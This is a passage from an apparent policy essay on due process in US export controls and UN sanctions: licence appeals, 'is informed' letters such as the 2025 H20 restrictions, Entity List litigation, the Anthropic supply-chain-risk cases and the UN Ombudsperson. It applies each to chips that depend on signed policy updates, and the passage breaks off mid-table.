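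A stay would not help this owner much either. From day 90 it needs a licence to keep renting out the 2,000 chips, and suspending a refusal does not create a licence. A stay is more useful against a revocation, because it can keep the old licence in force.

If the owner appeals on day 89 and the Under Secretary takes 60 days, the decision comes on day 149. Until then, the customer continues on 757 H200s, the most the owner can rent to such customers without a licence. The run ends around day 157 if the owner wins and restores all 2,000 chips at once, or around day 169 if it loses. A successful appeal would save less than two weeks, and the run would still finish more than a month late.

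The number of successful appeals would be the best evidence of whether the procedure works, but the most commonly quoted licensing figures don't show how many applicants appealed or won. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85 per cent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It probably refused fewer than the remaining 5,700 or so, because it can also return an application without deciding it, for example when the form has a serious error.

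### A licence requirement by letter

BIS can also impose a new licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter, named after the wording of the regulations. The company must then get a licence before making any sale the letter covers. Crowell & Moring (2024), a law firm, distinguishes these letters from other notices such as "red flag" letters, which alert a company to a suspicious customer.

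One source of this power is section 744.23 of BIS's regulations, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It applies when BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" that somebody will use goods for, or divert them to, certain purposes, including supercomputers in China. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must send the notice or direct somebody else to do so. The first notice can be oral if a written one follows within two working days. The section does not require a warning, a chance to reply or the agreement of another department.

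BIS may instead impose the same requirement by amending the regulations. An amendment is public and binds all exporters, but nobody can appeal against it under Part 756. A letter is private and can apply to a single company. That company can probably appeal and ask for a stay, because letters aren't among the decisions excluded from appeal. A stay would let it resume sales that needed no licence before the letter.

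These letters could also affect owners of installed chips. Section 744.23 covers goods for the operation, maintenance and repair of a supercomputer, and the export regulations treat software as an item that may need a licence. If accelerators needed a new policy update every three months, BIS might be able to stop one customer's chips by telling the manufacturer that it needed a licence to send the next update. Because the letter would go to the manufacturer, the owner would have to find out for itself why its chips had locked down.

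### The H20 letters of April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre chip, to meet the limits then in force on sales to China. On 9 April 2025, OPB (2025) carried a report that the Trump administration had backed away from restricting the chip. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China.

Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the speeds at which the H20 exchanges data with its memory and with other chips. The requirement covered sales to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them. The government said it was acting because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

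AMD faced the same restriction on its MI308. It warned in its *Form 8-K* (2025) of charges of up to about $800 million and said it expected to apply for licences, with no assurance of getting them. The law firm Miller & Chevalier concluded in *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* that BIS had apparently used "is informed" letters for both companies.

The wording of section 744.23 fits such broad letters awkwardly, because it refers to exports to "a certain end-user" and Nvidia's restriction covered every customer in China. Miller & Chevalier describe the letters as a tool that can cover a country as well as a company. If BIS relied on this section, Nvidia could have argued in an appeal that it doesn't allow a letter covering a whole country. The requirement also looked more like a rule than an individual decision, because it applied indefinitely to a whole class of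 chips and customers. Yet the public first learned the details from the companies' statements to investors.

Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion but reported one of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue, for the quarter that ended on 27 April. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the letter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth afterwards. Nvidia said on its earnings call that the charge covered inventory and purchase obligations for orders it had received before 9 April, and was smaller than expected because it could reuse some materials. The chip had no market outside China, and the government had allowed no grace period for selling the remaining stock. AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million, as it had predicted.

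Miller & Chevalier think BIS probably chose letters to act quickly and prevent buyers from stockpiling chips while it prepared a new policy. Nvidia's figures give this some support. Its H20 sales averaged about $64 million a day in the 72 days before the letter, and the shipments it then had to cancel would have averaged about $132 million a day over the last 19 days of the quarter. Chinese customers may have been stocking up, though Nvidia may also have planned to ship more at the end of the quarter for ordinary reasons. A month's notice would probably have let Nvidia ship billions of dollars' worth of chips. But the H20 had been on sale for more than a year, so BIS could have raised its concerns about supercomputers much earlier.

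The restriction eased after about three months, when Jensen Huang announced in July that the administration had approved H20 sales to China. AP (2025) reported that he and other technology leaders had been lobbying President Trump to reverse the restrictions. The government then began to issue licences, according to Fortune (2025), and a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers received them, but Nvidia recorded no revenue from H20 sales to China in that quarter. Nvidia's experience is weak evidence of how the formal appeal would treat a smaller exporter, which could not take its complaint to the President.

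### Objections to the letters

The chip industry complained about these letters long before the H20. BIS sent some to chip companies in 2022, a few weeks before it published its first broad controls on AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected because the letters forced companies to stop certain sales before the government had announced any rule. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says*, the trade lawyer Nancy Fischer said that BIS does not always send similar letters to a company's competitors. A company that receives a letter may then lose its Chinese customers to a competitor that sells much the same product.

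This complaint was weaker in April 2025. Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported that Commerce had confirmed the restriction also covered the MI308 and equivalent chips. But a company that has received a letter can't usually find out who else has. BIS could easily address this without giving buyers any warning by publishing each product restriction a few days after the letters went out, and either extending it to competing products or explaining why not.

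### The case for an appeal inside the agency

The Under Secretary is more senior than the officials who handle most applications and can correct a careless refusal quickly, but he is also responsible for the policy behind it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the current Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. That pressure favoured the exporter. An Under Secretary who was equally eager to stop sales would be a poor judge of an appeal against a refusal. And if cabinet members have already voted to refuse a licence, it's hard to imagine the Under Secretary overruling them.

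Another weakness of the appeal is that Part 756 does not require the Under Secretary to show the appellant the evidence he has read. He must consider any relevant documents available to BIS and may consult anyone else, so an owner could lose because of an intelligence report about its customer that the owner never had a chance to answer.

Appeals by foreign buyers and cloud customers may be rejected before the evidence is considered. Part 756 does not define "directly", and BIS could argue that a refusal directly affects only the applicant, and affects everybody else through the applicant. A buyer named in the application could reasonably dispute this, but a customer who only rents the buyer's chips would have a weaker case. If an exporter had listed that customer as a remote user under the January 2026 rule, the customer could at least show that BIS had considered it by name.

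Outsiders can seldom check whether BIS treats similar applicants alike, because BIS keeps licensing information confidential unless senior Commerce officials approve its release. Congress can also release it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) was published with records showing that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 per cent. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS defended its decisions by citing "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", and that Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year.

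Approvals are also a poor guide to how many chips China received. Kessler told Congress in July that exports of H200s had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping them to China.

Still, there are good reasons to keep the appeal inside BIS. Licensing officials have to predict what a foreign buyer will do, often from secret sources, and a judge has no obvious advantage at that. Thousands of applications a year are not approved, so a full hearing for each would tie up staff at an agency that is already slow. An automatic stay of every "is informed" letter would defeat the letter's purpose, because a company could ship its stock while the appeal was pending, and BIS has little hope of getting chips back from China. Without a stay, a company that wins its appeal can usually still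 make the sale, though perhaps at a loss.

These arguments support secrecy and a presumption against stays, but they don't require the head of BIS to make the final decision. An outside panel with security clearance, like the one for American pilots accused of being a threat, could hear licensing appeals within a fixed time.

The argument about irreversible exports also applies less clearly to chips already in a data centre. If BIS gave the Malaysian owner a 30-day temporary licence while it considered the appeal, no chips would go to China, and the customer could finish its run on day 120. But the customer could copy the finished model to Shanghai within hours, and if BIS fears that model, the effects of the temporary licence would be as hard to undo as a shipment.

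## The Entity List: listing without notice and the limits of the courts

BIS warns an exporter before refusing a licence, gives reasons and hears an appeal. It owes much less to a foreign company that it adds to its Entity List. The company may first learn of the decision from the Federal Register, and the appeal to the Under Secretary does not cover requests for removal from the list.

Listing cuts off a company's supply but does not switch off the chips it already has. Anyone, American or not, who wants to send the company goods, software or technology covered by the export regulations generally needs a licence, and BIS normally presumes that it will refuse. For some listed companies, a further rule covers products made abroad with US technology or in factories that rely on US equipment. Teter argues in *Out of Control* that this rule can stop a European carmaker from shipping an ordinary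 sedan to one of these companies. The rule also makes replacement accelerators very hard to buy, since nearly all advanced chip factories use American equipment.

If an owner's chips needed a new policy update every 90 days, losing supply could still stop them from working, because the manufacturer might need a licence to send each update. The same might be true after an "is informed" letter. The manufacturer might avoid needing a licence by posting its updates for anyone to download, because the regulations generally exempt published software.

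### Three votes to list, five to remove

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury. To list a company, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

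Moloney (2025) explains in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that the committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but can remove it only by unanimous vote. If all five departments vote, three can list a company and any one can keep it there. The unanimity rule therefore helps keep existing restrictions in place, whereas in the basic flexHEG procedure unanimity protects owners from new ones. As with licences, a department that loses a vote can escalate the matter, but the company cannot.

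The committee does not have to warn the company, show it the evidence or hear its side before voting. The notice in the Federal Register gives the name, the address and the licence terms, often with only a sentence or two of explanation.

Under section 744.16 of the export regulations, a listed company can then ask in writing for its removal. BIS reviews the request and the chair circulates it to the committee, which should vote within 30 days of circulation but can postpone the vote. This deadline doesn't cover BIS's own review. The committee's decision is final.

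Moloney found that Hefei Bitland, a Chinese technology company listed in July 2020, was not removed until October 2024. Three other companies waited about three years. These periods run from listing to removal, so they don't show how much of the delay the committee caused. Hefei Bitland may have applied late or needed time to change its business. But the total wait is what matters to a chip owner, and Hefei Bitland's 1,554 days would span seventeen 90-day update lifetimes.

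### Changji Esquel and the ultra vires claim

Changji Esquel operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the US government has found that Chinese authorities imprison Uyghurs and force them to work. In July 2020 the committee listed it with ten other Chinese companies. The published reason was that it used the forced labour of Muslim minorities. The company denied this, asked BIS for relief and sued in 2021. It alleged that the listing exceeded ECRA, broke BIS's own regulations, violated the APA and denied it due process.

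Normally a company in this position could ask a court under the APA to set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. But ECRA exempts the "functions exercised" under it from the APA's provisions on judicial review. Courts can still review some actions, including civil penalties, as Teter points out. An owner whom BIS fines for breaking a restriction can therefore get a fuller hearing in court than one who obeys it.

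What remains is an ultra vires claim, a lawsuit arguing that an official acted wholly outside the powers given by law. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) set out what the company had to show, writing for three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington:

1. Congress has not expressly ruled out every kind of judicial review. ECRA rules out only review under the APA.
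2. No other procedure exists for reviewing the claim.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

Nearly everyone who brings such a claim fails to meet the third condition. The D.C. Circuit has compared these claims to a "Hail Mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

Changji Esquel's best argument was that ECRA does not let BIS list anybody for abusing human rights. The section that creates the list refers to a policy of controlling weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on infrastructure, while Congress mentioned human rights elsewhere in the Act. The court replied that ECRA also lets the Secretary of Commerce take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit, and that Congress's silence on listing for human rights abuses was not a clear and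 mandatory ban. The judges also deferred to the executive on foreign affairs. Teter calls the court's reading of the statute poor, because the section that creates the list points only to national security grounds. The objection is reasonable, but a court hearing an ultra vires claim does not have to adopt the best reading.

The company also argued that BIS had not supplied the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. The judges doubted that breaking a regulation could ever count as ultra vires, and added that they would not examine BIS's factual findings in any case. Their refusal to review the facts is the more worrying part of the decision for a chip owner. Suppose BIS listed a data centre because a faulty location check placed its chips in the wrong country. Because the mistake would be factual, the owner could lose in court even with conclusive proof of it.

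The company had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the listing while the case continued. It argued that the harm it was suffering should make up for any weakness in its legal case. The court refused because even the most generous test required the company to raise a serious legal question, and it had not.

Changji Esquel included a due-process claim in its lawsuit but based its request for an injunction only on the ultra vires arguments. The due-process claim was therefore not part of the appeal, and the court did not decide whether the company should have had notice. Changji Esquel was still on the list when the judgment came, two years after its listing.

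In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney expects more challenges to BIS as a result, but thinks courts will probably still uphold its broad view of national security. Listed companies may gain even less than Moloney's prediction suggests, because the Court based its decision on the APA, which ECRA excludes, and the test in *Changji Esquel* was already harder for challengers to meet than the one *Loper Bright* abolished.

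### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

Eight years before *Changji Esquel*, the same court had ruled for Ralls, a Delaware company owned by two Chinese citizens, in another national security case. In 2012 Ralls bought four small wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had answered the government's questions but had never seen the evidence against it.

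In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the President had taken Ralls's wind farms without due process. The company should have received notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's findings, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure. The court did not return the wind farms or rule on whether they endangered the Navy.

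*Ralls* suggests that ECRA would not block a constitutional claim about notice either, since ECRA's bar mentions only the APA. But the company making the claim must have constitutional rights and an interest that due process protects. Ralls had both because it was an American company that had already bought American property, whereas a spinning mill in Xinjiang is in a far weaker position.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

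The Defense Department keeps its own list of companies it links to China's armed forces. ECRA does not cover this list, so a company can ask a court to examine the evidence.

The phone maker Xiaomi sued after the Pentagon listed it in January 2021, a step that would have barred Americans from trading its shares. The Pentagon had relied mainly on the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI, and on an award the Chinese government had given its founder. In March a judge suspended the listing because there was "plainly a lack of substantial evidence", and Xiaomi soon came off the list. Pagano's *Contrary to National Security* explains that a company on the Entity List could not have used the same argument. Courts therefore examine the Entity List less than the Pentagon's list, even though the Entity List does more to cut off a company's supplies.

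Filing a lawsuit is sometimes enough to get a company removed from a list, because a government that expects to defend its evidence in court has good reason to check it again. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) describes how the Pentagon removed Gowin Semiconductor in 2021 and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment in 2024, before a court had ruled on either case.

The D.C. Circuit ruled on notice in August 2026, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. It found that the label "Chinese military company" damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts, and that the two harms together triggered due process protections. Unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company before labelling it, disclose the unclassified material and let it reply in writing. The U.S. District Court for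 the Northern District of California quoted and applied this ruling nine days later in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

A company on the Entity List could use the argument about reputation, especially after a public accusation of forced labour. It might find it harder to show that it had also lost a legal right, because the Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with the United States.

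### Anthropic and notice after the decision

Two courts have disagreed about how urgent a case must be before the government can skip advance notice. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop contract terms that banned the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

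The District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It applied the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and focused mainly on the risk of error. The Pentagon's main stated fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The judge concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up this misunderstanding if the Pentagon had raised the concern first. Officials could easily make a similar mistake about what a chip's firmware can do, so this case is probably the best recent example of why notice is useful even when the decision-maker is confident.

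The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, under the second statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and so could hear Anthropic after excluding it rather than before. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority held that Anthropic had by then been heard and turned down, so any earlier failure to give notice under the statute was harmless.

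This reasoning is weak in one respect, because a company that answers after the decision has to persuade an official to reverse himself in public, which is harder than persuading him to wait. The Pentagon also allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which seems inconsistent with the claim of urgency, though the government could answer that a long removal needs to start early. Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented only on what counts as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November.

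The majority's definition could also affect chip makers. It covers a supplier that can "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the supplier's motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, writes in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges took "manipulate" to mean no more than skilful arrangement, operation or control. On that reading, a manufacturer that signs policy updates that can stop an accelerator might be a supply-chain risk to the Pentagon, even if another part of the government had ordered it to sign them.

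### Secret evidence

The right recognised in *Ralls* covers only unclassified evidence. Judges can read classified material in private without showing it to the company, so if the whole file is classified, the company may have to answer an accusation knowing only its outline.

The Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC has spent years trying to learn why the committee listed it in December 2022. Its lawyers could not demand the file as part of a challenge to the listing, so in September 2023 they used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld them all. It later released 17 pages in full or as additions and 124 in part, but withheld the rest, about three-quarters of the total.

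In October 2025 a judge ruled that BIS had not justified withholding Entity List documents from YMTC. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) reports that BIS had said release would cause "grave damage" but had not explained why. The judge also thought BIS had read ECRA's confidentiality clause too broadly. But he did not order BIS to release the pages, and he declined for the time being to read them himself. Nearly three years after its listing, YMTC had won only the right to a better explanation of why the pages were being withheld.

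The government has partly solved this problem for the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding aircraft. A court in Oregon ruled in 2014 that people on the list had no meaningful way to challenge their listing. Under the procedure that followed, which Donohue describes, the government tells US citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the list and, if they ask, which criterion they met. It also gives them an unclassified summary of the evidence, as far as security allows, and considers their reply before making a final decision. Appeals courts have since accepted the procedure.

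A summary would help a chip owner most when the accusation concerned something the owner could check. For example, "Your customer ran a 2,000-chip job in June" gives the owner something to answer and reveals little about the source. But if the accusation is that the customer's director secretly works for an army, even a short summary might expose an informant.

### Three chip owners

Suppose BIS decides on day 60 to stop a manufacturer from sending one owner the policy update that the owner's chips need by day 90. The decisions above imply very different treatment depending on who the owner is.

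| Chip owner | Constitutional claim | What the owner could expect |
|---|---|---|
| US company | Strong, because the chips are its property | Notice, unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before day 90, unless the government shows urgency |
| Foreign company with a US data centre | Fairly strong for the US chips, uncertain for chips abroad | The same for the US chips, and possibly nothing for the others |
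| Foreign company with no US property or presence | Practically none | Publication in the Federal Register and a request for removal |

The US company could not be on the Entity List, which names only foreign parties, so BIS would have to use a letter or another order. Thirty days is enough time for BIS to send its reasons and read a reply. But if a court accepted that the matter was urgent, the company might get its hearing only afterwards. Anthropic waited 91 days from the Pentagon's first notice to its final answer. If the chips stopped on day 90 and the owner won after the same delay, the chips would restart on day 181, and the cloud customer's unfinished run would end on day 211 instead of day 120.

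A foreign company with a data centre in Texas could cite *Ralls* and a 2001 decision in which the D.C. Circuit required notice for an Iranian opposition group with a presence in the United States. These decisions probably give the company's chips in Texas some protection, but they don't clearly extend to its chips in Johor. BIS could perhaps give the company a full hearing about the Texas chips and none about the Johor chips, even if the evidence were identical.

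The third owner is in the same position as Changji Esquel. *Challenging National Security List Designations in U.S. Courts* (Shi, 2026) notes that foreign companies often cannot bring constitutional claims when the APA gives them no remedy, whereas European Union courts hear challenges from listed parties of any nationality. This owner may well be the most affected by a chip rule, since US export controls apply mainly to accelerators abroad.

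A cloud customer could be worse off than any of the three, even if it is American. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew its approval of the home. They might have to move, but the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. A court would probably find that a customer whose training run stopped because BIS had cut off the data centre had no right to a hearing either.

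### Advance notice, stockpiles and reform

As with BIS's rules and letters, the main argument against warning a company is that it would stockpile. It might also move goods to a subsidiary with a different name. Courts take such risks seriously. Even the California judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before explaining why, because the money could otherwise disappear.

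But an owner whose chips need regular updates cannot stockpile updates that nobody has signed yet. If BIS warned the owner on day 60, its chips would still stop on day 90 unless BIS changed its mind. The warning would carry a risk, since the cloud customer could complete half of its 2,000-chip run in those 30 days. If BIS had good evidence that the run would produce a dangerous model, it could reasonably refuse to wait.

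The need for surprise also does not justify withholding an explanation once the listing is public. Moloney wants the committee to give each company the facts behind its listing and cite the part of ECRA it relies on. The model is the "Ralls letter", in which CFIUS now sets out its unclassified evidence. Moloney also recommends more staff, reports to Congress and realistic deadlines for removal. Pagano also argues for fuller reasons, and suggests wider use of a programme that approves trusted foreign buyers in advance. BIS could do most of this without a new law, but *Changji Esquel* leaves it under little legal pressure to do so.

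Shi goes further and proposes ordinary APA review as the minimum for every national security list, which would require Congress to amend ECRA. Judges already weigh intelligence about foreign companies in cases about the Pentagon's list. The government would object that they are poorly placed to do this, but the Xiaomi case suggests that they can at least recognise when the government has very little evidence.

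None of these proposals directly addresses the unanimous vote required for removal. Congress or BIS could make each listing expire after a year unless a majority voted to renew it, just as flexHEG rules lapse unless the approvers act. A single department could then no longer keep a company on the list by itself, though three together could still keep a dangerous one there indefinitely.

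## UN sanctions lists: appealing a decision made by several states

A company on the Entity List knows which government to sue. But if ten governments signed a policy update together, a court in any one of them could say that its government had no power to undo the decision alone, and international bodies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts. The United Nations has faced this problem for 25 years with its list of people and groups tied to Al-Qaida and, more recently, Islamic State. Every UN member must freeze the assets of anyone on the list, stop them from crossing its borders and prevent them from buying arms.

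### Names added by silence

The Security Council began these sanctions in 1999. A committee of all fifteen Council members runs them and decides by consensus. In 2001, a state would propose a name, and the committee would add it if no member objected, usually within 48 hours. The proposing state, known as the designating state, did not have to publish any reasons.

Removal also needed consensus, so a single objection could keep a name on the list indefinitely. Listed people could not apply for themselves and had to persuade their own government to take up the case with the designating state. In 2006 the Council created a "focal point", an office in the UN Secretariat that accepts requests directly, but at first the office did little more than pass them to governments. The Council did not tell the committee to publish its reasons until June 2008.

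### Yassin Kadi's two court cases

In October 2001, the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. The European Union froze his assets within days by adding his name to a regulation. Kadi denied supporting terrorism. He could not sue the Security Council, so he sued the EU institutions that had carried out its decision.

A lower EU court rejected his case in 2005. It held that it could review a Security Council decision only against the few rules of international law that bind even the Council. The European Court of Justice (2008), the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment on 3 September 2008. It reviewed only the EU regulation, not the UN's decision, and treated the regulation like any other EU law.

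The EU had never told Kadi why it had frozen his assets, so he could not answer the accusations and no judge could check them. The Court accepted that the EU did not have to warn him before the first freeze, because he could have moved the money. But it said the EU should have given him its reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. The Court left his assets frozen while it gave the EU three months to supply the reasons, according to Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008).

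The European Commission, the EU's executive, obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee and sent it to Kadi. He replied, and in November 2008 the Commission decided to keep the freeze. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010, but the Commission, the EU's Council of Ministers and the United Kingdom appealed. While the appeal was pending, Kadi used a new UN procedure, and the committee removed him from its list on 5 October 2012, almost eleven years after adding him.

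The appeal continued anyway, and the Court ruled for Kadi on 18 July 2013. An authority that freezes somebody's assets must meet three requirements:

1. It must give reasons specific enough for the person to answer.
2. It must let the person answer, and examine the reply carefully.
3. If the person disputes the reasons, it must produce evidence for at least one that would justify the listing by itself. The person does not have to prove the accusation false.

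The accusation that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists failed the first requirement, because it did not name the firms or the extremists or say when this had happened. *Commission v. Kadi*, a law-journal note on the case, explains that most of the other reasons were detailed enough. They failed the third requirement. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the Commission had no evidence beyond the UN's summary.

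The Court also held that an authority may have good grounds for keeping evidence secret from the listed person, but must show it to the judges. The judges then decide whether the secrecy is justified and whether a summary would give the person enough information to respond.

The EU institutions, the United Kingdom and the Court's own adviser, Advocate General Bot, had argued for a much lighter review. There was a reasonable case for this, because if each region's courts can reject a UN listing, a terrorist financier can move money to wherever the courts are most demanding. Kadi's victory also doesn't prove that the accusations were false. In March 2012 a US federal court, which had the American government's file, upheld a separate US freeze on his assets. But the Commission had asked European judges to approve a freeze of several years based on a summary that nobody in Brussels could check.

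A government that signed a policy update because of another approver's intelligence could end up like the Commission in *Kadi*, defending a decision in court without having seen the evidence for it. If its courts followed that ruling, the government would need to see the evidence before signing.

Chip owners might have more trouble than Kadi did finding a local law to challenge. Kadi won because the UN's decision had no effect in Europe until the EU passed its own regulation, which a European court could annul. An accelerator that checks the approvers' signatures would apply their decision without any local law. A court in one of the ten approving states could perhaps order its government to support an exemption, but the chip would still reject the exemption without the other nine signatures.

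### How the Ombudsperson works

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, fifteen months after the first *Kadi* judgment, and gave it much more influence in June 2011. The Ombudsperson is an independent reviewer who examines requests for removal from the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list:

1. The listed person sends a petition. If the Ombudsperson accepts it, the office forwards it to the committee and to the states concerned.
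2. For four months, which the Ombudsperson can extend to six, the office collects information from governments and does its own research.
3. For another two months, or up to four, the Ombudsperson puts the case to the petitioner, usually interviews them in person, and writes a report.
4. The report recommends keeping or removing the name. The test is whether the information available now gives a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing, so somebody who has left a group can succeed even if the original listing was right.
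5. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the recommendation is removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless, as a notice from the United Nations explains, all fifteen members want to keep it or the matter goes to the Security Council.

By 28 March 2025 the UN Ombudsperson's office had accepted 112 petitions, according to *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*, a report by Richard Malanjum, the former Malaysian chief justice who was then Ombudsperson (Malanjum, 2025). The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 (about 69 per cent) and refusing 33. The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. Only six petitions had come from organisations alone, so the office has had little experience with companies.

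The three cases that ended in the six months before the report all took more than a year:

| Case | Collecting information | Dialogue and report | Committee stage | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 182 days | 121 days | 79 days | 382 days | Stayed on the list |
| 109 | 183 days | 122 days | 116 days | 421 days | Removed |
| 111 | 182 days | 122 days | 85 days | 389 days | Stayed on the list |

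The Ombudsperson used the full extension at both of the earlier stages in every case. The successful petitioner waited longest because a recommendation to remove a name starts the 60-day wait, whereas the committee could reject the other two petitions on the day it heard the report. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) records that the committee removed another name on 9 June 2025. This was probably case 110, which had begun sixteen months earlier.

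An appeal that took 382 days would not help a cloud customer with a 60-day training run unless the rule was suspended for that customer in the meantime. UN sanctions stay in force during an appeal, but since 2002 governments have been able to release frozen money for food, rent, medical treatment and legal fees. This exemption is a little like the baseline ruleset proposed for chips.

### Evidence, money and the other lists

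Since the Ombudsperson's office opened, critics have complained that it depends on what governments choose to disclose. Charity & Security Network cites a UN special rapporteur's 2012 finding that the Ombudsperson could not order a removal or force a state to hand over information. Both limits remain. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified material, but one state had not replied at all in the three cases that had just ended.

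If a state withholds its evidence, the Ombudsperson may find too little to justify the listing and recommend removal. The petitioner is worse off when a state shows its evidence to the Ombudsperson but forbids disclosure, because the petitioner may then have to answer an accusation without knowing what supports it. After the decision, the office sends a redacted version of the report, which is more than BIS gives companies on the Entity List. Malanjum was wary of a proposal to publish the reports in successful cases, because states might share less in future.

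The office also lacks secure funding, staff of its own choosing and control over matters as basic as travel. In November 2023, the Ombudsperson said that the UN's political department had to approve all the office's travel in advance (United Nations, 2023). The department had never blocked a trip, but no rule prevented it from doing so. By 2025 the UN was short of cash, and Malanjum had to cancel an interview with a petitioner and meetings with officials. The committee extended the case by two months so that he could travel later. Translation was also taking longer, which delayed decisions.

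Malanjum considered these interviews essential for judging a petitioner's credibility, the kind of question on which an in-person hearing is most useful under *Mathews v. Eldridge*. His consultant's contract depended on approval of the budget. In March 2025 he submitted his resignation, effective from October, although the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) had reappointed him until February 2027. He gave no reason for resigning in his report.

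As of 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the office's own page on the United Nations website. Supporters of the office can cite this record, but the European Court of Justice held in 2013 that even the improved procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

Many people who could use the office may not know it exists. After adding a name, the UN must notify the diplomatic missions of the relevant states within three working days, and it relies on those states to tell the person. Malanjum suspected that this partly explained why so few petitions came from some regions, and he raised the matter with governments in South-East Asia. Similarly, a cloud customer who relies on the chip owner to pass on news of a policy update may not hear about it.

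People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the Ombudsperson and must go to the focal point. Under the focal point's original rules, a request for removal failed if no committee member recommended it within a set time. The Council widened the focal point's role in 2024 but did not give it the Ombudsperson's power to make a recommendation that takes effect by default. A group of mostly European states has long wanted to extend the Ombudsperson's powers to more lists.

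One reply is that the other lists serve different purposes. Marchi-Uhel (2016), then the Ombudsperson, described UN sanctions as supporting political settlements and nuclear non-proliferation as well as counter-terrorism. Governments may want to offer to remove a name as a concession in peace talks, and they couldn't do so if an independent reviewer had already removed it. States that had agreed to limit AI training could make the same argument, particularly if they expected to renegotiate the limits.

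### Reversing the default

Before June 2011, the Ombudsperson could collect evidence and report on it, but removal still needed every member's agreement. The 2011 change reversed what happens when the committee disagrees:

| Members who want to keep the name | Before June 2011 | Since June 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Removed | Removed |
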